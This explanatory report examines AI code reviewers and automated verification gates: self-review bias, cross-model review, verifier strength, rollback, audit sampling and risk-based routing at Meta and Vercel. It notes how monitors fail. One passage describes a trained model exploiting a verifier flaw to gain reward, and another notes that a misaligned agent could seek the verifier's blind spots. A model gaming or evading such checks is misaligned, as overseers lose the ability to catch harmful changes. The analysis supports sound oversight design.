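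Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort, 47% at medium and 45% at high, so nearly all the improvement came from going from low to medium. It rejected only two of the 35 correct patches at each setting. The average review cost 4 cents at low effort, 9 at medium and 12 at high. Two smaller Claude models improved more between medium and high, but even at high effort they accepted about half the wrong patches.

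Suppose that 100 of every 600 incoming patches are wrong, which is close to the rate Shen and colleagues found for Django patches that pass the benchmark. At medium effort, Opus would reject about 53 of the 100 wrong patches and 29 of the 500 correct ones. About two in three rejections would be justified, so on these figures the model would be useful for advising engineers on which patches need their attention. But it would be weak as the only check, because it would accept 47 wrong patches and raise the share of correct patches among those accepted only from 83% to 91%.

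The true figures may be somewhat better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. The reviewer may therefore have been right to accept some of them. An AI model identified those 32 patches, and no person has checked its judgement. The researchers' company makes software that uses this kind of AI review as a gate, so it would have benefited from a better result.

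### When writer and reviewer are the same model

Suppose the agent wrote the retry loop assuming that no reply means no charge. A second copy of the same model may make the same assumption and find nothing wrong. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) puts this objection in statistical terms. If a writer gets 20% of difficult cases wrong and an independent reviewer misses 20% of those errors, only 4% of the cases contain an undetected error. If the reviewer goes wrong on exactly the same cases as the writer, the figure is 20%. The argument is strongest when the reviewer has no separate specification, because the reviewer can then compare the code only with its own idea of what the code should do.

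OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code in Codex. To check whether this causes a problem, Trębacz and colleagues compare how often the reviewer raises useful points on AI-written and human-written changes. They consider it "similarly effective" on both, and the rates are fairly close, at 46% and 53% respectively.

However, those percentages count only what happens after the reviewer comments, and a shared blind spot would keep it from commenting. The test with known problems is more direct because it measures how many of them the reviewer finds. In that test, the reviewer did consistently better on human-written code, and its results on AI-written code fell faster as its allowance shrank. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so could different or harder bugs in AI-written code. The test could also understate how much the reviewer misses, because it includes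 only problems that an earlier reviewer had found and so excludes any fault that every version of the model overlooks. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no clean direct measurement.

Part of models' bias toward their own work comes from reviewing it in the conversation where they wrote it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate their own patches, either in the conversation where they had written them or in a new one. In a new conversation, a model would rate a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same reply that produced it, mostly because it rated faulty patches more generously. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect. A company can therefore remove much of this bias by starting the review in a new conversation.

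A fresh session doesn't change what the model learned in training. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined models that converted old programs from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in the older language and 3.5 in the newer one, so an unchanged line can give a different result without raising an error. When the models reviewed their own conversions, they caught about 68% of such errors overall, but the rate ranged from zero for one model to 100% for the model that had made the most errors. In some reviews, the model described the difference in division correctly but then concluded that the program's behaviour hadn't changed.

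### Whether a different model helps

A reviewer from another developer may have different blind spots, but may also be worse at reviewing. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and a reviewer returned it unchanged or corrected, without running any code. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

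| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex had written 33 failing programs. When the two models reviewed them, Codex repaired 21 and Claude repaired 26. Claude had written 10 failing programs, and each reviewer repaired three. But Codex also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, while Claude broke only three of its own. In this experiment, the strength of the reviewer seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model from the one that wrote the program. A reviewer that only comments would do less damage, because a person could reject a bad correction.

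Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit from mixing models. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The 56.7% was also the best result among several possible pairings of the same reviews. Software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

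The two models' findings overlapped more than chance would predict, even though the models came from different developers. Claude found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their findings had been independent, they would have had about 24 in common, but they had 35, presumably because some errors are easy for any model to find and others are hard for all of them. Neither model found the remaining 65. If the lost reply is a fault that most models overlook, the shop gains little by adding another AI reviewer, whereas a test for lost replies would expose the fault whichever model had written the code.

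## Measuring a verifier and deciding what may run unattended

A company can tolerate a verifier that makes mistakes if it knows how often they happen and can undo any changes the verifier wrongly approved. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, propose ways to measure both. They work at Uniphore, a software company whose platform reads the records of its AI agents' work, looks for failures and writes changes to fix them. An automated verifier then approves or rejects each change. Wang and Qi wanted to know which of these changes could safely go live without a person's approval.

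### Agreement with a reference

Verifier strength is the Matthews correlation between a verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same cases. Wang and Qi measured it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests by talking to a simulated customer and changing records in a database. They ran an agent four times on each of 20 airline tasks and scored the 80 runs in two ways. The reference was a program that compared the final database with the expected one and, in four runs, also checked what the agent had told the customer. The verifier was a language model that judged each run against written statements of what should have happened.

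| | Reference passed the run | Reference failed the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI judge passed it** | 30 correct admits | 4 false admits | 34 |
| **AI judge failed it** | 8 false rejects | 38 correct rejects | 46 |
| **Total** | 38 | 42 | 80 |

If A and R are the numbers of correct admits and correct rejects, and a and r are the numbers of false admits and false rejects, then:

strength = (A × R − a × r) ÷ √[(A + a)(A + r)(R + a)(R + r)]

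For the AI judge, this is (30 × 38 − 4 × 8) ÷ √(34 × 38 × 42 × 46) = 1,108 ÷ 1,580, or about 0.70. A verifier that always agreed with the reference would score 1, and one that always disagreed would score −1.

Each of these verdicts covers a single run, and the gate decides on a change by comparing how many runs the agent passes with and without it. A strength of 0.70 therefore measures how well the judge recognises a successful run, and only indirectly how well the gate chooses between versions of the agent.

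The figure is also less certain than one would expect from 80 runs, because the judge's 12 errors came from only three tasks. It accepted all four failed runs of one task and rejected all four successful runs of each of two others. When Wang and Qi allowed for this by resampling whole tasks, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.36 to 1.00.

### Why accuracy can flatter a verifier

The judge was right about 68 of the 80 runs, an accuracy of 85%. A verifier that passed everything would have been right about 38, or 47.5%, but its accuracy is this low only because more than half of the runs failed. In the earlier example where 20 of every 1,000 changes are bad, such a verifier is right 98% of the time, but its strength is zero. It never rejects anything, so R and r are both zero and the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which counts as 0 by convention. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*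 (2024), a statistics paper, attributes the measure's reliability to its use of all four counts.

Strength can still rank two gates in the wrong order because it ignores how much harm each kind of error does. The lenient gate in that example admitted 4 of the 20 bad changes and rejected 49 of the 980 good ones, which gives a strength of 0.43. The strict gate admitted 2 and rejected 196, which gives 0.24. Yet the strict gate wastes fewer hours overall if a false admit wastes 100 times as many hours as a false reject. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) argues for instead using expected cost, which weights each kind of error by the harm it does.

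Strength also depends on how common bad changes are. The lenient gate admits 20% of bad changes and rejects 5% of good ones. Its strength would be 0.76 instead of 0.43 if it had the same error rates on a test set that was half good and half bad. A company that measures strength on a balanced test set therefore can't compare the result with a minimum based on live traffic, where most changes are good.

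Wang and Qi found two verifiers with similar strengths that leaned toward opposite kinds of error. The AI judge accepted 10% of failed runs and rejected 21% of successful ones. A program that compared the agent's actions with a list of expected actions had a strength of 0.67, but accepted 21% of failed runs and rejected 12% of successful ones. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

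They recommend a separate limit on the false-admit rate where false admits are harmful. The upper end of the rate's confidence interval should fall within that limit. For the AI judge, the upper end is about 37%, because its four false admits all came from one task. Treating the runs as independent would have given a misleadingly low 20%. To show that its rate is at most 5%, a verifier would need to make no false admits on about 59 separate tasks that the reference marks as failed, but the airline benchmark has only 50 tasks in total.

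### When the reference is wrong

A verifier's measured strength can fall when the verifier is right and the reference is wrong. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports reference errors in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. In one airline task, the policy allowed the agent to compensate a customer for a delay only after changing or cancelling the booking. The customer wanted neither, but the reference answer included a $150 payment. If an agent correctly refused to pay and an AI judge passed that run, comparing the judge's verdict with the reference would record a false admit.

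Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists known problems in the grading or description of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The database check is also easy to pass when the correct outcome is to change nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the original tasks.

The benchmark's developer has since corrected many airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*. If any of the 20 tasks that Wang and Qi used were still faulty, the 0.70 figure could be too low or too high. A single wrong answer key could explain all four of the judge's false admits.

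### A gate that always returned 0.250

A verifier can run every time and still catch few errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents checked their own finished work in 99.5% of cases on average, yet many wrong results remained after the check. Wang and Qi found a more extreme case on their own platform, where a gate had stopped responding to part of what it was meant to check.

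Before the platform fine-tunes a model (adjusts its weights by training it on examples), it collects past runs into a training set. An AI judge scores the set's diversity from 0 to 1, and the platform won't train on a set that scores too low. The judge's instructions are to favour sets built from many different starting tasks and to mark a set down if a few tasks supply most of the examples. The prompt includes the share of examples that come from the largest task.

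The researchers tested the production gate on sets built from three starting tasks, raising the largest task's share in four steps from 33% to 83%. They ran the judge ten times at each step, and it returned 0.250 all 40 times. It also returned 0.250 when they removed every mention of imbalance from the prompt. Until then, the company had assumed that the gate worked, because it always returned a score.

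Because the score is constant, this gate would admit every such training set, however lopsided, at a cutoff of 0.2 and reject them all at 0.3. Someone would probably notice sooner if every set was being rejected.

An engineer could easily have tested this gate and found nothing wrong. With six starting tasks instead of three, the same judge lowered its average score from 0.94 to 0.37 as the imbalance grew. For a different agent, the judge responded properly with three starting tasks but returned a constant score with four, five or eight. Nine of the 37 configurations gave the same score at every level of imbalance.

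All nine used the production judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested. That is weak evidence, because 33 of the 37 configurations used the same model. But when Wang and Qi gave all three models identical inputs based on three starting tasks, only the production judge failed to respond to the imbalance.

Rewording the instruction solved the problem. The new version set a maximum score of 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples, and the judge followed this rule in all 16 settings where it applied. A rule that precise doesn't really need a language model, since ordinary code can check whether a share exceeds 50%.

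### Two tests for a gate

Wang and Qi recommend two tests that would have caught this failure. Neither needs a trusted reference.

The first is to delete the property the gate is supposed to judge and see whether the score changes. The tester copies a real input, removes all information about the property and runs both versions the same number of times. Replacing the information with a neutral value isn't enough, because the judge might respond to that value. The online shop could give its AI reviewer a retry loop with an idempotency key, then the same loop with every trace of the key removed. If the scores are the same, the reviewer is ignoring the key. The test on Uniphore's gate took 40 calls to the model.

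Passing this test shows only that the gate responds to the property. If removing the key lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.93 and the threshold was 0.85, the gate would pass the test and still let the double charge through. The shop would need to compare the gate's verdicts with a reference to detect this error.

The second test checks whether the settings that the gate depends on took effect. For each setting, the tester sends an input that would produce a different answer if the system ignored the setting. Three of the settings that Wang and Qi checked failed:

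- The provider's interface rejected requests that required the judge to use a tool while also using extended reasoning.
- The company's own gateway removed the required output format from requests and forwarded them without any warning.
- The judge models rejected attempts to set the temperature, which controls how much their answers vary.

They ran these checks in August 2026 with one provider and one gateway, so other systems may behave differently.

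Both tests need repeating when the model or prompt changes, since a gate that worked before the change can fail after it. Wang and Qi also treat a verifier's strength as unmeasured after any such change. They suggest labelling a fixed, balanced set of runs once and having the verifier score that set again after each change.

A fixed set of labelled runs can reveal a change in the verifier but not a change in the agent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifiers used to train language models, describes a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers at first but only 17% once the model producing the answers had become stronger. Old runs from a weaker agent would not have exposed this decline. A company whose agents keep improving therefore has to add recent runs to the set and label them too.

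### What a rollback restores

Recoverability describes how cheaply a company can undo a bad change. Wang and Qi divide it into three measures:

- *Re-approval* is 0 if the company kept the old version and can simply put it back. It is 1 if someone or something has to create an undo, which must then pass the verifier.
- *Restoration fidelity* is the share of test tasks that have the same outcome after the undo as before the change.
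- *Blast radius* is the share of test tasks whose outcome differed while the change was live.

Neither the agent nor the simulated customer behaves the same way every time, so some outcomes differ even when nobody changes the agent. The researchers ran the unchanged agent twice to see how much variation to expect.

| What they measured | Result | Unchanged agent, run twice |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes that matched the original after restoring a stored prompt (20 tasks) | 95% | 95% |
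| Outcomes that matched after each of three regenerated undos (30 tasks) | 75%, 83% and 90% | 98% |
| Outcomes that differed while each of three changes was live (50 tasks) | 24%, 28% and 24% | 8% |

Restoring the stored copy was bound to work, since the restored prompt was identical to the original, and it serves as a comparison for the regenerated undos. For those, Wang and Qi hid the old prompt and asked the system that writes the changes to reverse a change. On average, the regenerated undos' match with the original agent was 16 percentage points worse than normal variation would explain. The three undos were close rewrites of one another, so they are three tries at one kind of undo.

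The gate rejected all three, which shows another problem with losing the old version. A bad change would have stayed live until the system produced an undo that the gate accepted or a person stepped in. Keeping a copy of the old prompt takes almost no effort and avoids this.

The live changes altered 17% of task outcomes beyond the normal variation, with a confidence interval from 8% to 27%. Of the 38 outcomes that differed, 20 got worse and 18 got better. Blast radius is better understood as the reach of a change than as the damage it does, since any change that improves an agent also has to alter some outcomes. It is still worth measuring because the average success rate hardly moved and wouldn't have revealed the 20 worse outcomes, which matter to the customers affected even if others got better answers.

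The benchmark also leaves out lasting effects of real actions, such as the shop's double charges, which remain after a rollback. Wang and Qi therefore call their blast radius a lower bound and recommend tracking side effects at the point where an agent calls a tool. Cuadron and colleagues offer some support for focusing on those calls. In their tests, each extra or missing action that changed data was associated with 55% to 96% lower odds of success, while extra or missing searches mattered far less.

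### A rule for acting without sign-off

Wang and Qi allow a change to go live without human sign-off only if re-approval is 0 and the verifier's strength meets a chosen minimum. If nobody has measured either value, or only one has been measured, the platform makes no decision.

| | Old version kept | Old version lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Strength measured and high enough** | Runs unattended | Human sign-off |
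| **Strength too low or not measured** | Human sign-off | Human sign-off |

A refusal differs from a rejection, which means the verifier found the change to be worse. For each refusal, the platform records what was missing so that a person can see which changes are waiting and why.

At Uniphore, this allows edits to an agent's prompt, tool definitions and skills to run unattended. Weight updates still need sign-off because, although the company can switch back to the previous weights, the verifier for these updates is an AI judge of the kind that returned 0.250.

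The researchers argue that a strong verifier and easy rollback can't substitute for each other. Even a strong verifier makes some mistakes, and these would be permanent if the old version weren't kept. If the verifier is weak, the system would keep replacing one poor version with another, even with easy rollback.

The first half of this argument goes too far if it applies to every irreversible change. Permanently deleting an unused draft does so little harm that a reliable verifier could decide alone. A person who takes over may also do worse than the verifier, as the paid testers did when they stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Wang and Qi require the verifier's strength to be measured, but not the person's. A company could measure both by giving its reviewers some of the labelled cases it uses to test the verifier.

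The rule may be too permissive for the shop's payment service. The shop keeps its old code, so re-approval is 0, and a verifier with a high measured strength could still miss the lost reply. The rule accounts for blast radius only indirectly, through the higher minimum strength a company should set where a false admit does more harm. It would be safer for the shop to check whether it can restore its customers' accounts as well as its code, and to treat changes that move money as irreversible if it can't.

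### How well the evidence supports the rule

The rule assumes that weaker verifiers choose worse changes. To test this, Wang and Qi had a simulated gate choose among eight versions of the airline agent's instructions. They could create a verifier of any strength between 0 and 1 by reversing some of the reference's verdicts at random. The loss in the table is the share of new tasks solved by the version a perfect verifier would have picked, minus the share solved by the version this verifier picked.

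| Chance of reversing a verdict | Verifier strength | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 6.7 |

The losses grew as expected, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks, from online retail, showed no trend. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20. The eight versions were also so similar that a useless verifier, equivalent to picking one at random, would lose only 6.9 points on average.

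The loss at a strength of 0.60 is small because random errors narrow the gap between two versions but leave the better one ahead on average. Suppose one version solves 60% of tasks and another solves 50%. If a verifier reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, the two appear to solve 56% and 50%, so averaging over enough runs will usually identify the better version.

Errors that follow a pattern do not average out like this. One study that Gupta and Joshi review reversed the rewards for 40% of a model's training questions, which lowered its final score on a mathematics test only from about 76% to 72%. In another, the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The model learned to exploit this and answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. Those models had many training steps in which to find the flaw, far more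 opportunity than an agent would get from a gate choosing among eight prompts. Still, the AI judge's errors were not random either, since it repeated each one in all four runs of a task. Wang and Qi's experiment may therefore understate the harm a weak verifier can do.

A strong verifier doesn't guarantee a real improvement. Even when the reference chose the winning version, that version scored 20 points higher on the tasks used to select it than on new ones, though this difference, too, was not statistically significant (p = 0.08) and didn't recur in retail. Part of such a gap comes from picking the highest of several uncertain scores, which favours versions that scored well by chance. Wang and Qi suggest judging each version by the lower end of its confidence interval and keeping some tasks that the gate never uses for selection.

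They set no universal minimum for strength. In the airline data, losses began to rise at a strength of 0.41 when the gate averaged 60 runs per version, 0.56 with 30 runs and 0.49 with 15. They advise each company to decide how large a loss it can accept, then find the lowest strength at which the upper end of the loss's confidence interval stays within that limit. Finding that strength requires candidate changes that differ enough in quality.

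The AI judge's estimated strength of 0.70 is above all three of those figures, but the lower end of its interval, 0.36, is below them all. Under the rule, the judge could approve prompt edits unattended if the company used the estimate, but the edits would need human sign-off if the company used the lower end. The cautious choice would be to use the lower end, at least until the company had tested the judge on more than 20 tasks.

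Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits from start to finish, and only on the benchmark. Their verdicts on tools, skills and weights follow from the definitions. They derived the rule from their employer's platform alone and applied it after the fact. The paper does not cover adversarial or misaligned agents. An agent trying to get a harmful change admitted would look for cases the verifier gets wrong, so a strength measured on ordinary runs would be a poor guide to how well the verifier would stop it.

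### Auditing a sample of admitted changes

A company that lets changes go live unattended can still have people audit some of them afterwards. If auditors choose n of these changes at random and find no bad ones, they can be 95% confident that the share of bad changes is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note mainly for surgeons, takes this "rule of three" from a 1983 paper by Hanley.

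The rule follows from the formula used earlier for comprehension audits, because the chance that n random changes are all good falls to 5% when the share of bad ones is about 3/n. A clean sample of 60 therefore gives an upper bound of about 5%, and a clean sample of 300 gives 1%. (The exact sample size for 5% is 59, which is where Wang and Qi's 59 tasks come from.)

The bound is an upper limit, though it is easy to mistake for an estimate. If 2% of admitted changes were bad, a sample of 60 would contain none about 30% of the time. A bound of 1% on 10,000 changes allows up to 100 bad ones, any of which might be a double charge. If the auditors find one bad change, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for a sample of 300.

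The calculation applies only if auditors draw the sample at random from all the admitted changes. It doesn't apply if they pick changes that look interesting or examine everything from one quiet afternoon. The bound also covers only the period they sampled. If the company then switches to a new model, the agents may make different mistakes, so the auditors need a new sample.

The simple rule also assumes that auditors recognise every bad change they examine. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling in financial audits, separates the risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample from "nonsampling risk", which includes missing an error in a document the auditor has read. A larger sample reduces only the first risk. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked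 for it.

If auditors recognise a share s of the bad changes they see, the bound becomes about 3 ÷ (n × s). When they find no bad changes among 300, the bound is 1% if they recognise every bad change, 2% if they recognise half, and about 7.4% if they recognise only 13.6%, the rate at which the paid testers stopped dangerous commands. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* collects methods that allow for the same problem when testing a herd for an infection with an imperfect test.

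A single value of s hides differences between faults. Auditors who don't know about lost replies will recognise almost none of the changes with that fault, and examining all 10,000 changes would hardly help them. The shop can estimate s by mixing changes with known faults into the sample without telling the auditors which they are. The estimate will probably be too high, because the faults someone thinks to plant are also the ones auditors are most likely to know about.

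## Sending only risky changes to people

A company can estimate how risky each change is and ask a person to review only the risky ones, instead of having people read every change or auditing a sample afterwards. How risky a change should be before a person reviews it depends on what a review costs and how much good it is likely to do.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that a change is bad, L the loss if it takes effect, and q the chance that a reviewer catches a bad change. Let c be the cost of the review, including delays and any good changes the reviewer wrongly stops. Without a review, the company loses p × L on average. With one, it pays c and still loses p × L × (1 − q). The review is therefore worthwhile when

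p × L × q > c

Suppose a bad change costs the online shop $10,000, a review costs $50 and the reviewer catches half of the bad changes. The break-even probability is 50 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5), or 1%. With a perfect reviewer it would be 0.5%.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) contains a proof of the perfect-reviewer case, in which an AI agent should act alone only if it is at least 1 − c ÷ L sure of being right, which is 99.5% here. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for mistakes after the handover, but its senior agent takes over the task instead of vetoing a bad result. At the last step of a task, handing over is worthwhile only if p exceeds (1 − q) + c ÷ L, where q is now the chance that the senior agent gets the task right. If that chance is 50%, the break-even probability is 50.5%. A reviewer who catches half of the bad changes is worth asking at a much lower probability, because most good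 changes pass the review.

The value of q is easy to overestimate. It should be the reviewer's catch rate for bad changes that have already passed the automated checks, since those are the ones a reviewer can still stop. Anthropic's paid testers stopped only about 5% of the planted commands that the classifier had missed. With a 5% catch rate, the shop's break-even probability would be 10%.

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of bad changes as they receive more changes to review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person whose reliability falls as the number of requests rises, so the best threshold depends on the load. Suppose the shop lowers its threshold, which doubles the number of changes it sends to people and halves their catch rate. The added changes are less risky, so fewer of them are bad, and the reviewers will catch fewer bad changes in total than before.

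### Finding the risky changes

At Meta, very few changes cause serious incidents, and a model can partly predict which ones will. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) describe the company's Diff Risk Score in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*. They trained a language model on past diffs, each labelled with whether it had caused an incident. The model takes a new diff's title, test plan and code as input, and the score is the probability it assigns to the "incident" label.

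They tested the model on 181,052 diffs from one part of the company in 2023. There were 305 incidents, a rate of 0.17%. The last column of the table is derived from their results.

| Diffs ranked by risk score | Share of all incidents | Incidents per 10,000 diffs |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 26.2% | 88 |
| Riskiest 10% | 42.3% | 71 |
| Riskiest 50% | 88.5% | 30 |
| Safest 50% | 11.5% | 4 |

Human reviewers had probably missed the diffs that caused these incidents, because Meta (2022) required people to review every diff "without exception". If reviewers had caught half of the bad diffs, the rates before review would have been twice as high. With the shop's costs and a break-even probability of 1%, review would then be worth its cost only for roughly the riskiest tenth of diffs.

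But a serious incident at Meta may cost far more than $10,000. If it costs $1 million, the break-even probability falls to 0.01%, and review would be worth its cost even for the average diff in the safest half, where about 0.08% of diffs would have been bad. If reviewers catch only one in twenty of those bad diffs, however, the break-even probability rises to 0.1%, and review is no longer worth its cost. So a low risk score doesn't by itself justify skipping review. The decision also depends on the potential loss and on reviewers' catch rate for such faults, which is rarely measured.

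A risk model can still choose which changes to hold back better than a list of sensitive files can. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on past changes at Meta. Experts had named the most important parts of the code, and holding back every diff that touched them would have stopped 27.3% of diffs and 38% of incidents. Using a risk model to hold back the same number of diffs would have stopped 60.8% of incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes a similar model at Amazon's Prime Video that found 78.8% of risky changes in held-out data.

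### RADAR, stage by stage

Meta first used the score during code freezes, periods such as the holiday season when it restricts changes to avoid outages. By 2026 it was also using the score to decide which diffs could skip human review. Adams and colleagues described this system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), in May of that year. A diff that fails any stage of RADAR goes to a human reviewer.

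RADAR first sorts diffs by who or what wrote them. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many places. Others come from RACER, an AI agent that follows runbooks, which are prepared prompts for tasks such as removing unused code.

| Source of the diff | Usual risk threshold | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | People approve the codemod once, and no AI reviewer reads each diff |
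| Codemod that uses a language model | Safest 20% | People approve its configuration |
| RACER runbook | Safest 20%, or 50% for runbooks with a strong record | No incidents and few reverts or rejections in 60 days |
| Person | Safest 5% | The author has a suitable role and belongs to an on-call team |

Each organisation within Meta can set its own thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for automated sources so much that the risk score has almost no effect there, and it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

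The next stage applies fixed exclusions. Diffs to open-source code, to code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley controls and to code that requires additional reviews always go to a person. RADAR also blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or target sensitive areas, along with any whose name contains certain words, such as "test". Human-written diffs must also avoid certain files and phrases. These exclusions are crude, but they can protect code where a mistake would be unusually damaging. The risk score can't do this reliably, because it estimates how likely an incident is and not how much damage it would do.

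The score must then fall within the permitted percentile. Next, an AI reviewer reads the code and must place every part of the diff in a safe category, such as formatting or removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any warning sign, such as a possible bug or a large structural change, sends the diff to a person. Adams and colleagues don't report how often verdicts at that confidence are wrong.

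The automated builds and tests must also be in an acceptable state. An approved diff from an automated source then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it. Daily caps, from 10 to 2,000 diffs per runbook, limit the damage a faulty prompt can do before anyone notices.

If a human-written diff passes the checks, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it later. If it also meets a stricter standard, nobody has to review it. The author can still ask for a human review in either case.

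### Two changes on their way through

Suppose the shop uses a similar system, and an agent following a runbook deletes a discount function that nothing calls any more and that doesn't affect the accounts. The diff's risk score is higher than that of 30% of diffs, which is acceptable because the runbook has a clean record but would be too high for a new runbook. The AI reviewer classifies the diff as removal of unused code with a confidence of 9, the tests pass, and the shop merges the diff after an hour. The main danger is that some program calls the function by a name it assembles while running, which a search of the code would miss.

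The retry loop that can charge customers twice would probably fail at the first stage, because it came from a one-off request, not an approved runbook. If an engineer submitted it under their own name, the system would treat it as human-written. It would then have to fall outside the exclusion for code that feeds the accounts and rank among the safest 5% of diffs, which is unlikely for code that charges cards.

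The AI reviewer might be the weakest barrier. RADAR's safe categories include defensive programming and improved error handling, and a retry loop looks like both. If the loop lacks an idempotency key, nothing in the diff looks suspicious. The source check and the exclusions would send the loop to a human reviewer without detecting the flaw, and the reviewer would still have to know that a request can succeed even if its reply is lost.

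### One third and one fiftieth

By the time Adams and colleagues wrote their paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, at up to 25,000 a day, and merged 331,720 (62%) of them. The reviewed diffs were reverted at one third the rate of other diffs and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. The paper gives only these ratios, but if other diffs still caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, the reviewed diffs would have caused about 18 incidents instead of about 900.

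Most of the difference could come from selection. In the 2023 data, the safer half of diffs caused incidents at about an eighth of the rate of the riskier half, although people were supposed to review both. RADAR also selects by source, type of change and the AI reviewer's verdict, so an even lower rate is unsurprising. Each safe diff that RADAR takes also makes the remaining diffs riskier on average, which improves the ratio even if RADAR's own diffs cause as many incidents as before.

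The incident and revert rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is, because both are per diff reviewed and RADAR did not merge 38% of the diffs it reviewed. If nobody merged those diffs, they couldn't have caused incidents or been reverted. In that least favourable case, the incident rate per merged diff would still be only about one thirty-first of the comparison rate, and the revert rate would be a little over half of its comparison rate.

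Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal. They report in a footnote that experts examined every incident and, as the awkward wording seems to mean, concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. That would suggest a very low q for these changes, but the experts made this judgement after the fact, and the footnote doesn't explain how they reached it. A better test would be to send a random tenth of the diffs that RADAR approves to human reviewers, without telling them about the approval, and count the faults they find.

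The results also don't show how AI-written diffs fared, because the paper combines their outcomes with those of human-written diffs and codemods with fixed rules, which may be much safer. RACER was merging about 3,000 diffs a week at the time of the study, far fewer than the 25,000 that RADAR reviewed on its busiest day, so the AI-written diffs could have had a much worse record than the average without changing the average much. Some of the diffs counted as human-written probably also contain AI-written code.

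Meta also relaxed a risk threshold, from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, and 26.31% passed the verification stage. Adams and colleagues write that the change increased approvals without making production less safe, but they give no approval rate from before it. Their revert and incident ratios cover all 535,290 diffs, so readers can't tell from them whether the newly admitted diffs did worse. Other rules and models may have changed at the same time.

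The paper describes further limitations. Engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident or revert a sound diff as a precaution, and it can be hard to tell which of several recent diffs caused an outage. Meta also has extensive automated tests and releases changes gradually, so the same rules might allow more damage at a company without these protections.

### A fall of "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%" compared with human review. Taken literally, that is impossible, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. They may mean that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer (4.3 times as long), which would make RADAR's median about 77% lower. If they mean 3.3 times as long, RADAR's median was about 70% lower.

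They also report a 35% fall in the median time that diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review. Selection may again explain part of both reductions, because simple diffs tend to close quickly whoever reviews them. The researchers compared how the groups changed over time, but they did not publish the full model, so outsiders can't check how well it corrects for selection.

### The same kind of change, with and without review

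Vercel, a company that hosts websites, has published a comparison that RADAR lacks. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a language model that labels each pull request as low or high risk. Requests that affect payments, security or data integrity should count as high risk and always need a human reviewer. Requests that change 100 or more files also always need a human reviewer. Low-risk requests can merge without one.

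Engineers merged 671 low-risk requests without review and later reverted none. Another 513 low-risk requests still received a review, and engineers reverted two. These two groups are much more comparable than those in Meta's figures, but engineers could choose to have a request reviewed and may have done so when they were worried about it. There were also only two reverts. If reverts were equally likely in both groups, both would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. The company's upper bound for the revert rate without review is 0.6%, compared with an observed 0.39% with review, so skipping review could still have slightly increased the rate.

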